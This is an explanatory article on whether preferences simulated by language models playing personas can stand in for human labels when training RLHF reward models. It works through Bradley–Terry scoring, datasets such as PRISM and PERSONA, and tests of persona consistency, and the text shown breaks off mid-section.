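# Can synthetic persona preferences stand in for human preferences in reward learning?

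## What are synthetic persona preferences, and what does reward learning need from them?

Synthetic persona preferences are the choices a language model makes between possible AI responses while playing a described person. The description, or persona, may depict an invented person or reconstruct a real one. Developers use these choices to train reward models, which score each response for how much people would like it. Ordinarily, a reward model learns from the choices of human raters, and developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs many choices. A developer who wants the chatbot to adapt to individual users also needs to know who made each choice, and few such choices from real people are available. A language model can supply them cheaply and in any number. Whether they can replace human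 choices depends on how developers then use them.

### One label, from persona to preference pair

Suppose the persona is a 58-year-old bus driver in Ohio who goes to church every week. The prompt is "Should my son leave school at sixteen to work?" Response A is a blunt two-sentence opinion, and response B sets out the considerations under five headings. The developer gives all of this to a language model, called the labeling model, and asks which response this man would prefer. The model picks A. The developer then stores the prompt and the two responses, labeled as chosen and rejected, which together form a preference pair. The developer also stores an identifier for the persona, to record whose preference it is supposed to be.

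Current systems use synthetic persona preferences for training. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for example, gives a language model profiles of readers and has it judge fact-checking explanations on their behalf. Those judgments train a system that rewrites explanations for each reader.

For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) drew personas and prompts independently, so that no topic would be tied to one kind of person. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The researchers assumed the persona would prefer the rewrite and labeled the pair accordingly. When they checked by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate held across the full set of 317,200 pairs from 1,586 personas, GPT-4 would reverse about 12,700 labels. A bigger worry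 is that the preferred response is always a rewrite and the other a first draft. A reward model could do well on such data by telling rewrites from drafts, while learning little about what each persona prefers.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

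Here r(A) is the reward, or score, of response A. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the bus driver picks A 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that we can recover only differences in reward from choices, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself.

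The reward model is typically a pretrained language model in which engineers have replaced the final output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it by minimizing this loss over n preference pairs:

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ⁺ the chosen response and yᵢ⁻ the rejected one. With a gap of 1 in favor of A, a label for A adds −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the sum, and a label for B adds 1.31. Training moves the scores to bring the total down. If a developer collects many labels on one pair and the model is flexible enough, the gap settles where the predicted probability equals the share of labels for A. A 73% share holds the gap at 1, and an 80% share pushes it to log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

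All this assumes that one number per response is enough. No set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so no Bradley–Terry reward model can match the data from a labeler whose choices form such a cycle, as human labelers' choices do. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert argues that essentially all the classical conditions for representing preferences by a single utility function fail in RLHF, because people's preferences drift while they label, shift with framing and involve several dimensions at once. A persona might fit the Bradley–Terry model better than any human does. Its labels would then be easier to learn from, but that would not be evidence that they are right.

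### Pooled and personalized reward models

Most reward models don't use the identifier. A pooled reward model, r(x, y), trains on everyone's labels together and gives a response the same score whoever is asking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when people differ, such a model ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited data and every pair being equally likely to come up. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others.

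How often a response wins depends on how many people prefer it, not on how strongly they prefer it. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the information appears and 20% gain 10 units. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so including it is better on average. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores that response higher. A better fitting method would not solve this, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the average reward across users cannot be learned from anonymous choices when users differ.

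A personalized reward model, r(x, y, u), takes the user u as a further input. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to build one. The simplest is to train a separate reward model for each user. A developer can also train one shared model and put the user's identifier in front of the prompt, or learn a short vector for each user while also fitting a generic user, so that the model can draw on other users' data for people with few labels. Personalization matters more when users' preferences diverge further. In one set of eight simulated users that the paper examined, the majority's choice matched one user's choice only 33% of the time, so a pooled model would predict that user's choices less accurately than random guessing.

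All of these methods require a record of which user gave each label. Without it, disagreement among labels is ambiguous. If anonymous labels on a pair split 50/50, everyone may be unsure and answering at random, or there may be two firmly opposed camps. The anonymous data are identical in both cases, but a developer should average out the randomness in the first and personalize for the camps in the second.

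Asking the same people the same question twice distinguishes random answering from opposed camps. Among people who answer at random, one person's two answers differ half the time, just as two strangers' answers do. In the opposed camps, strangers still differ half the time, but nobody contradicts themselves. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves more generally that disagreement between people, minus people's disagreement with themselves, is exactly half the variance that comes from lasting differences in taste. A third possibility, that people have no preference and picked only because the form made them, shows up only if they may abstain. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent once her tastes are fixed, which fails if she remembers her first answer, and the paper's tests use only simulated data built to match the theory. Even so, personalized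 reward learning needs several labels per user, with the user's identity attached.

### Why human labels of this kind are scarce

The best-known public source is PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was collected in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants filled in a survey about their background, their values and how an AI model ought to behave. They then talked to language models about subjects they chose, with some conversations steered toward values or controversy. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The best-rated model continued the conversation, offering two answers a turn. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings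 of responses from 21 models. Each rating is linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and detailed profile.

The ratings support the case for personalization. For US participants, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among those shown.

The 68,371 ratings are a useful amount of data for a pooled model, but they provide little data per person. Kirk and colleagues report that 1,396 participants went on to the conversations, so each gave about 49 ratings on average. Four ratings of answers to one message yield six preference pairs, but all six concern the same message, so the number of pairs overstates how much a person has revealed. After filtering for users with at least five pairs, and for prompts and pairs on which tastes plausibly differ, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025)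 retained 723 PRISM users with a median of 22 pairs. Dong and colleagues found that the best method for new users needed somewhere between 30 and 300 pairs to approach a reward model trained on that user's full data. Those users were simulated and perfectly consistent, so real people would probably need to provide more.

The alternatives are mostly worse. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, has gathered far more votes, but *PEARL* (2026) rules it out for personalization because the votes have no lasting user identifiers. One release of 33,000 conversations does distinguish its 13,383 users, but the same *SynthesizeMe!* filters cut them to 131, with a median of seven pairs each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept 40 annotators from a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with about 3,750 pairs each. That is plenty per person, but the data covers only 40 people and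 one narrow task.

Participants' wages can be a fairly small obstacle to collecting human preferences. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or roughly £16,000 for 1,500 people before fees and staff time. Commercial data costs far more. Lambert puts a typical contract at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away and terms that often restrict release. Privacy is another obstacle, since a record of what an identifiable person thinks about abortion is sensitive even with the names carefully removed. Samples are also limited to the people a platform can recruit. PRISM's participants all speak English, and they skew White, Western and educated.

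Human ratings also become outdated. PRISM's ratings are of 2023 models limited to about 50 words a response. Castricato and colleagues built personas because, they complained, a developer with a new model cannot ask the same people to rate it. Some participants can be reached again, though. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, re-recruited 530 of them, about a third, two years later.

Personas avoid nearly all of these problems. The developer can query one persona ten thousand times, ask it the same question twice, or have a thousand personas judge the same pair of responses. PRISM has almost no pairs judged by many people, because its participants wrote their own prompts. But personas offer these conveniences whether or not their answers are any good.

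### Four meanings of "suitable"

Someone who calls a set of persona preferences suitable for reward learning could be making any of four claims:

- Each persona is coherent: it gives the same answer when asked again, and its choices fit together well enough for a reward function to reproduce them.
- The set has learnable differences: personas disagree with one another in ways that a personalized reward model can pick up and predict.
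- The choices match real people, either one by one or in the proportions found in a population.
- A reward model trained on the choices serves real people, who end up with responses that suit them.

These are only loosely related, and each one does not necessarily support the next. Suppose there are two real users: Ida, a professor who likes short answers, and Tom, a bus driver who likes long ones. A developer writes a persona for each from their occupations and has a labeling model choose between a short and a long answer to the same hundred questions. The model relies on stereotypes, so it picks the long answer every time for Ida's persona and the short one every time for Tom's.

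Both personas are perfectly consistent, so a personalized reward model would easily learn the difference between them and predict all 200 labels. But none of those labels match the real Ida's or Tom's preferences, and a chatbot trained on that reward model would give each of them what the other wanted. A pooled reward model would still be correct, because the real labels would also have been split into 100 for short answers and 100 for long ones.

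If every pair contains a sensible answer and gibberish, personas will agree with real people almost perfectly, but there will be no differences between personas worth learning. Describing the personas in more detail doesn't guarantee such differences. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) simulated people's preferences about designs and found that personas with no features gave nearly the same answers as detailed ones, and that both fitted the real answers about equally badly.

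This makes it easy to misclassify published checks. The 96% in *PERSONA* is GPT-4's agreement with labels that its own rewriting had produced, so it is evidence of coherence. Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people for a human check, and GPT-4's agreement with them was substantial (0.6 to 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance). But those people were also imitating the personas, so their agreement is decent evidence that humans and GPT-4 interpret a description similarly. The check did not ask people who fit the descriptions what they themselves prefer.

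Even labels that match real people exactly may not lead to a model that serves them, because people can prefer things that work against their own interests, as Kirk and colleagues warn in the PRISM paper. Labels may also match people at only one level. In PRISM-X, simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models being compared, but on individual judgments they agreed with people far less than people agreed with themselves. That may be good enough for a developer deciding which of two chatbots to release, but it is a poor basis for learning what Tom wants.

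## Where do the personas come from, and what does each source build in?

The bus driver from Ohio's description gave his age, job and church but didn't say whether he likes blunt answers, so the labeling model had to fill that in. Everyone who makes personas has to decide where such preferences come from. A developer can write them into the description, let the labeling model guess them from facts about the person, take them from existing reward models, or infer them from a real person's choices.

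The choice of where personas come from determines some results before anyone measures anything. If a developer tells half the personas to want short answers and the other half to want long ones, a later finding that they disagree about length only reflects those instructions. Current practice largely goes back to two datasets from 2024, PERSONA and PersonalLLM, whose creators disagreed about whether written descriptions can produce varied preferences at all. The problem is easier to see in a simpler design from 2023.

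### Tastes written as opposites

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, skipped the biography and wrote the tastes directly. They picked three dimensions and gave each a pair of conflicting instructions:

- Expertise: an elementary school student could easily understand the response, or only a PhD student in the field could.
- Informativeness: the response is concise, or it leaves out no background information.
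- Style: the response is friendly and funny, or it is unfriendly.

A persona takes one instruction from each dimension, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 personas. The method is usually called P-SOUPS.

To make training data, the researchers took 10,000 prompts and had a language model write two responses to each while following one of the six instructions. GPT-4 then chose the response that followed the instruction better. The researchers also added a neutral response and a negative one, and used a fixed rule to rank the first two responses above the neutral one and the neutral one above the negative one. GPT-4 therefore judged only one of the four comparisons that the reward model saw for each prompt, and the other three followed from the rule.

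These personas are almost certain to disagree because their makers wrote them as opposites. They are also much simpler than people. Each has the same preferences on every subject, so none prefers short answers about recipes and long ones about tax. None falls between the two extremes of a dimension. As many personas prefer unfriendly answers as friendly ones, which would be unlikely in a survey of real people. GPT-4 labeled with only one instruction at a time, so the labels don't show how a person would trade friendliness against brevity. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that real individuals may not fit a list of preferences fixed in advance. To address this, they made the list easy to extend and added "sassy" and "sarcastic" as examples.

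Twenty-four crowdworkers compared responses from the finished chatbots on 50 prompts, but nobody checked GPT-4's labels. The researchers compared their own method, which trains a separate model for each instruction and averages the models' parameters, with a rival that trains a single model on all eight combinations. Their method had the higher average win rate when GPT-4 was the judge (55.2% to 52.5%), but the rival did better when the crowdworkers judged (58.7% to 55.3%). The gaps are small and the prompts few, but the disagreement gives some reason to doubt that GPT-4 can replace human judges, even when the desired qualities are spelled out.

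### Census facts, guessed tastes

For PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues drew on the public records of the American Community Survey, in which each row holds one respondent's answers. These rows are more useful than published totals because they show how traits combine in one person. Totals give the share of Americans who are 73 and the share born in the Philippines, but usually not the share who are both.

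The researchers sampled attributes from these records and used GPT-4 to discard self-contradictory profiles, which removed about 8.5%. They drew scores for the "Big Five" personality traits from published frequencies, and core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 then filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The finished personas include a ten-year-old in third grade who is "too young to have political views" and a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, with an income of $178,900, a green thumb, extremely high openness and a habit of talking with her hands.

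The resulting personas closely match the US census on the attributes that the researchers compared, but the census doesn't measure what people want from a chatbot. GPT-4 had to guess what a retired Filipino-American gardener, for example, would want, and matching the census on age and income doesn't correct a bad guess. Demographics may not even bear on most questions. When Castricato and colleagues had models summarize the relevant parts of a persona before answering, age and lifestyle were among the details that the models dropped most often. GPT-4 may also have removed a few realistic personas when it filtered for consistency, since real people sometimes have unusual combinations of traits.

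To build the pairs, the researchers started with 8,011 prompts from PRISM and kept the 3,868 that GPT-4 judged likely to divide opinion, so the data overstates how often people disagree in ordinary use. Each persona received 200 pairs, half for training and half for testing, for a total of 317,200. GPT-4 wrote the preferred response in each pair for one persona, so the dataset doesn't have different personas judging the same two responses. Measuring how often personas disagree requires querying them again on shared pairs.

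The rewrite instructions told GPT-4 that the persona "prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion, and that the revision must have fewer tokens than the original. Presumably the aim was to stop the rewrites from growing, as revisions by language models tend to. But the same instruction applied to all 1,586 personas, whatever their profiles said. To the extent that GPT-4 followed it, a reward model could do well on this dataset by always choosing the shorter response.

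In PERSONA's fairly small human check, 80 people also played the personas. The check covered 20 personas, with four people and ten questions for each. PERSONA compared GPT-4 with the majority choice of three of the four people, which smooths over differences in how individuals read a profile.

A developer can also drop the census and have a language model invent the people from scratch. This is the cheapest source, but the model's tendencies alone then determine how many of the personas are bus drivers and how many of those bus drivers are liberal. Castricato and colleagues let GPT-4 invent only the open-ended parts of their personas, and to guarantee variety, they chose the categories it had to fill in. If the same model also labels the pairs, its stereotype of a bus driver affects the data twice, first when it writes the persona and again when it chooses as that persona. The persona may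 well be very coherent, because the same stereotypes shape both its description and its choices.

Researchers who use personas often don't address these questions. *Whose Personae?*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies published between 2023 and 2025. In 65% of them, the main text did not discuss whether the personas were representative, and 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population". A third reused existing persona datasets unchanged, along with whatever was built into them. The review recommends basing personas on real data where possible, but warns that this doesn't guarantee an experiment will resemble how people use chatbots.

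### Tastes borrowed from reward models

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) has no written personas. It gives three objections to describing a person and asking a model to choose. The main one is that such personas are too much alike. The paper also objects that guessing people's tastes from their race or gender is reductive and arguably discriminatory, and that GPT-4 is expensive and changes over time in ways outsiders can't inspect.

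Zollo and colleagues tested persona prompting with 1,000 personas from PersonaHub, a large public collection. They put each persona's description into the prompt of a reward model and had it score eight responses to each question. A majority of the personas preferred the same response on close to 90% of the questions, compared with about half of the questions for the users the researchers built themselves. This is decent evidence against this way of using personas, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because a reward model isn't trained to play characters and may have made little use of the description. The paper's abstract also calls attribute prompting homogeneous "relative to humans", but no humans judged the same responses in this experiment.

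Their alternative was to take ten existing reward models and treat each simulated user as a different weighted average of them:

Rᵢ(x, y) = Σ_b wᵢ_b · RM_b(x, y)

Here RM_b(x, y) is the score that reward model b gives to response y, and wᵢ_b is the weight that user i puts on that model. Each user's weights are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares of a whole. Its parameter α controls how even the shares are. When α is large, every user weights the ten models about equally, so they all have nearly the same preferences. At the small values the researchers used, from 0.01 to 0.1, most users put most of their weight on one or two models. A developer can generate a million users this way, but each user's preferences will be a weighted mix of the same ten models.

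Zollo and colleagues wanted answers that these users could disagree about, so they collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight strong language models answer each one. Ordinary preference data often pairs a good answer with a bad one, and they expected the reward models to agree on such pairs.

This construction makes some preferences impossible. Suppose all ten reward models score response A above response B, by margins between 0.2 and 3. Every user's margin is a weighted average of those ten, so it also lies between 0.2 and 3, and every possible user prefers A. A mixture can rank first a response that none of the ten models ranks first, but it can't reverse a pair on which they all agree. The researchers chose the ten for doing well on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, which makes the models more likely to miss the same preferences. If all ten score curt answers below the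 alternatives, no simulated user will share a real person's preference for curt answers, however many users the developer draws.

The weights also stay the same across prompts, so a user's tastes can vary by subject only in the ways the ten models' scores do. A user who always picks the higher-scoring option can't make contradictory or cyclic choices, so a perfect coherence score would follow from the arithmetic. And because the simulated users have no descriptions, nobody can tell what kind of person each one is supposed to be.

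The only comparison with people used survey questions. In the preprint, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) had the simulated users answer questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion polls, and measured how closely the spread of answers matched the public's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. But for Black respondents, Ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.823, close to the simulated users' 0.833 and well above the 0.702 of the far more capable text-davinci-003. The measure therefore probably depends more on how spread out the answers are than on insight into people. The polls also ask about topics like hiring software and hobbies, which is quite different from asking people to choose between two chatbot responses.

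Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users depict human behavior faithfully. They wanted a hard, repeatable test for personalization methods, which only requires users with hidden tastes that a method can try to discover. Training a reward model for real people on these users' choices would require the users to be more realistic than their makers intended.

### Tastes inferred from a real user's choices

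The other way to avoid guessing from demographics is to start with choices people have made. *SynthesizeMe!* builds its personas from the choices of PRISM and Chatbot Arena users. These are matched personas, meaning that each represents one real person, and researchers can test it on that person's other choices.

The method has three steps:

1. A language model looks at pairs that the user has already judged. Knowing nothing about the user, it reasons about which response this person would prefer and makes a guess. The method discards the reasoning behind wrong guesses, repeats the process on ten random subsets of the user's choices, and keeps the batch that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user.
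2. The model reads the surviving explanations and writes a persona from them.
3. With the persona in its prompt, the model goes through the user's past choices again, and the method selects a set that helps it predict. These become worked examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and the examples. A labeling model can use it to choose between two responses the user has never seen.

The first step keeps an explanation only if the model guessed the choice correctly without knowing whose it was. This introduces a bias, because the choices that make somebody unusual are the hardest to guess this way and so the most likely to be discarded before the model writes the persona. The remaining explanations may also be wrong. A user who picked the shorter answer may have wanted brevity, or may have noticed a mistake in the longer one.

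The main result is a gain of 4.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena. Using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, the method predicted 61.97% of users' held-out choices, compared with 57.57% for a system that imitates ChatGPT's memory by keeping a running list of facts about the user. Unlike the checks on PERSONA, this one used the users' own preference labels. But each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

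It's also not clear that the persona had anything to do with it. The researchers tested the parts separately, and on Chatbot Arena with the 70B model they found:

| What the model saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.69% |
| The written persona only | 53.70% |
| The example choices only | 61.97% |
| Both | 61.97% |

Adding the persona to the examples changed nothing, and the persona alone did slightly worse than no information at all, though within the margin of error. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the persona alone did help, raising accuracy from 53.70% to 57.39%. A second test suggests why the persona adds so little. PRISM's participants had stated in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. Personas written by the 70B model matched 56%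 of the time, but personas paired with random users still matched about 46% of the time, so most of the descriptions are probably too generic to distinguish one user from another.

Past choices still helped the model more than demographics did. On PRISM, the 70B model reached 53.89% accuracy when given a user's demographic details and 57.76% when given example choices. This source needs data from real people, which developers hoped to do without. It can use a user's existing choices to predict their choices on new pairs, but it can't do this for users who have made none. Where plenty of human data exists, a simpler approach did better. A pooled reward model that the researchers trained on the two datasets reached 71.48% on Chatbot Arena.

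### When the only check is plausibility

People who invent personas have no real person's choices to check the simulated ones against, so they often ask raters whether the simulated choices seem believable. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent and unusually well-documented example. The researchers wanted to train an assistant that offers help unprompted, and to teach it when people would rather be left alone.

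The personas were 1,000 adults sampled from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a ready-made collection generated from census statistics. GPT-4.1 wrote a week's schedule for each one. At various points in the week, a simulated assistant proposed something, and a language model playing the persona responded with whether the proposal was welcome, why, and what the persona would have liked instead. After each block of interactions, the model summarized what had helped or annoyed the persona, and later prompts included that summary. This produced about 100,000 training examples, which are not preference pairs but depend in the same way on a model's prediction of what someone would like.

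Five raters then reviewed 600 of the examples, giving 1,000 ratings. They marked 67.4% as usable, 24.9% as borderline and 7.7% as unusable. Xuan and colleagues combine the first two and report that 92.3% were at least acceptable. They present this as evidence that the preferences are plausible in context, but say it doesn't establish realism at the level of individuals.

That caution is right because more than one choice is usually plausible. Suppose 60% of the men who fit our bus driver's description would pick the blunt answer about his son, and 40% would pick the long one. Raters will find either choice believable and give both the same rating, even though the blunt answer matches more of these men. Either choice could also be wrong for a particular driver every time he is asked.

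Raters may also share the labeling model's stereotypes. Ida's persona from the previous section, a professor who wants thorough answers, would pass because it seems believable, even though the real Ida prefers short answers. If raters saw her actual choices next to her job title, they might well mark them as less realistic than the persona's. Screening personas for plausibility could therefore remove the people whose data a personalized reward model needs most.

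Raters who look at examples one at a time also can't tell whether a population has the right proportions, because each example can be plausible on its own. Xuan and colleagues compared their schedules with the American Time Use Survey, which they had reweighted to match their personas. Work and productivity made up 24% of the simulated activities but 6.5% of the real ones, while commuting and transport made up 8% instead of 17%.

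Plausibility ratings are still useful for discarding bad examples. If a persona with no dog asks for reminders to walk its dog, a rater will notice, and a developer should delete the example.

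## Does a persona give the same answer when asked again?

Raters who look at a single answer can't tell whether the labeling model would give it again. If the bus driver's persona picks the blunt reply about his son today and the long one tomorrow, a reward model trained on only one of these choices will learn it as his preference. The developer can check for this without human data by asking twice. It is harder to decide what to change the second time and how much agreement to aim for.

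### Three ways to ask again

A developer can test repeatability in three ways:

- Repeat the identical question, leaving the persona, the two responses and their order unchanged.
- Swap the order of the two responses. A persona that responds to their content will still pick the same text.
- Paraphrase the persona, keeping its facts and tastes but changing the words.

Repeating an identical question mostly measures the randomness in the labeling model's output, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, so its answers nearly always match, even if the persona is gibberish. A persona that always picks the second response would also pass this test perfectly, but it would fail the swap test on every pair.

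Order effects are common when language models judge responses, even without a persona. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of responses that contain advertising, had eight models judge responses in both orders. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, and even the best model's rate was 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, a small, old model.

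These errors often favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that changed when the order of the responses changed, and 794 of them favored whichever response came second. Asking again in the same order would reproduce that bias. Randomizing the order turns these verdicts into random labels, but if the developer always puts, say, the rewritten response second, the reward model will learn to score rewrites higher.

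Swapping the order of the responses doesn't reveal every effect of layout. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the scoring rubric changed which response was rated best for 15–41% of prompts.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's κ

The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of answers that repeat. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's κ corrects for this:

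κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two rounds of answers were unrelated. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a persona judges 100 pairs of responses twice and gives the same answer both times for 85 of them. In each round, it picks the first response (A) about 70% of the time and the second (B) about 30%. If the rounds were independent, it would pick A both times in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and B both times in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Then κ = (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64.

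The same 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70 if the persona picked A half the time, but only about 0.17 if it picked A 90% of the time. Raw agreement and κ can also rank judges differently. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) measured agreement between judges and found that pairs of people agreed more often than pairs of language models (94.4% versus 90.9%) but had a slightly lower κ (0.80 versus 0.81).

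The value of κ also depends on what A stands for. If A is the first response, κ discounts a habit of picking whatever comes first, which is useful. If A were "the shorter response", a persona with a strong, consistent preference for brevity would nearly always pick A, and κ would treat much of its consistency as chance. A developer should therefore report both numbers and say what the labels mean. Neither number replaces the swap test, because a persona that chooses by position on the same 30 pairs every time can still score well on both.

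### High κ, fragile preferences

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, ran all three tests on the same personas. Their method infers from a user's choices how much that user values each quality of a text, then merges models that each specialize in one quality accordingly. The users were written personas, played mainly by Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The personas judged summaries of radiology reports, image captions and short stories.

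The personas judged each pair in both orders, which gave four possible outcomes: a preference for A, a preference for B, a tie, or a verdict that depended on the order. They then rejudged 451 pairs of summaries about thirteen hours later and 200 pairs of captions in a shuffled sequence. Across personas, κ between the first and second judgments was 0.90–0.97 for summaries and 0.92–0.99 for captions. When a persona preferred one item both times, it chose the same item in at least 99.6% of cases.

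These are excellent scores, but the labeling models ran at temperature 0, which made them likely. They also counted a verdict as repeated if it depended on the order both times. Many verdicts did depend on it. When personas compared a personalized model with an equal merge of all the specialists, the average shares of order-dependent verdicts were:

| Task | Model personalized with 100 choices | Model personalized with 500 choices |
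|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Image captions | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| Stories | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The share also varied by persona. When personas compared the original model with the equal merge, it ranged from 14.4% to 28.8% for summaries and from 17.0% to 30.0% for captions.

In the summary row, both columns used the same personas, labeling model and reports, and only the personalized model's summaries changed. A persona's repeatability therefore depends partly on the pairs being compared, and a score from one set of pairs may not hold for another.

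The paraphrase test produced the most worrying result. Shen and colleagues built a personalized model for each of two personas, then had both personas choose between the two models' summaries. One persona, Ward, is a hospital clinician who considers missing information worse than extra length. The other is an emergency doctor who wants the urgent conclusion first, in as few words as possible. Under its original description, Ward preferred the model made for it, although 49.4% of its choices depended on the order in which the summaries were shown.

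After the researchers paraphrased Ward's description, that share rose to 73.4%. Only 119 clear preferences remained, and Ward's own model won 34.5% of them, so the new wording had reversed the apparent preference. Yet Ward's κ on identical repeats was at least 0.90. The other five pairs of personas tested this way kept their preferences after paraphrasing, so this kind of failure may be fairly uncommon, but a developer who only repeated the same prompt would not find it.

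### What dropping inconsistent answers does to the data

Shen and colleagues fitted their models only to pairs that received the same clear preference in both orders. This is reasonable, since a verdict that flips with the order provides no obvious label, but the remaining pairs aren't a random sample. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Dropping inconsistent pairs therefore tends to remove the close calls and keep the easy ones.

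Leaving out ties and order-dependent verdicts makes test scores look better than they should. For summaries, the models personalized with 500 choices beat the equal merge in 88.4% of clear verdicts, but the figure fell to 74.0% when Shen and colleagues counted every tie and order-dependent verdict as half a win. The same change lowered the win rate against a method that trained a separate model on each persona's choices from 57.6% to 51.0%, too close to 50% to show which was better.

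Accuracy figures for a reward model can mislead in the same way. Suppose a persona answers 65 of 100 pairs consistently, and the reward model predicts 90% of those answers but only half of the rest. A developer who drops the 35 inconsistent pairs will report 90% accuracy, but accuracy on all 100 is 76%. The dropped pairs still matter because users will ask the chatbot questions where the choice between responses is close.

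Filtering also distorts training. Suppose a persona picks A over B 60% of the time, at random, and the developer keeps only pairs of answers that agree. Both answers favor A with probability 0.36 and B with probability 0.16, so A's share of the surviving labels is 0.36/0.52, or 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward rises from log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 to log(0.36/0.16) ≈ 0.81. This holds for any probability p, because

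log(p² / (1 − p)²) = 2 log(p / (1 − p))

Keeping only repeated answers therefore doubles every reward gap between responses. The ranking of the responses stays the same, but the reward model overstates how consistently the persona prefers one response to another. This calculation assumes independent answers with no position bias. With position bias, the distortion will be different and harder to predict.

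A developer can avoid most of this by keeping both answers and training on a 50/50 label when they conflict. The developer can also estimate each model's position bias and correct for it, as *DIAL* (2026) does using verdicts from both orders. Its estimates stayed stable when the researchers added artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time, while methods that ignored order got worse. A developer that drops pairs anyway should at least report how many it dropped for each persona.

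Combining repeated answers into one score can hide inconsistency too. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives each persona a personality questionnaire five times, in shuffled order, and takes the median as its score. That makes the score steadier, but a reader who sees only the median can't tell whether the five answers were 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

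### Randomness as a false cure for stereotypes

Developers sometimes add randomness because personas can be too stereotyped without it. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, studied this stereotyping in political surveys. They gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and had the models answer as those people. Across three model families and three US surveys, the simulated answers to unrelated questions were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the real ones. For example, a persona's view of climate policy predicted its view of veterans' health care far better than a real respondent's did.

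Raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding a life story all reduce the excess correlation. Bang and colleagues asked whether these usual remedies make personas individual or just erratic.

One of their surveys made this possible. Its 622 respondents answered 14 questions on a seven-point scale, and most answered them again ten days later. The correlation between the two rounds gives the human test-retest reliability. For personas, the researchers calculated the same quantity from the model's answer probabilities:

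reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona)

Unlike raw agreement, reliability depends on how much the personas differ from one another. If they all give nearly the same answer, reliability can be low even though each one rarely changes its answer.

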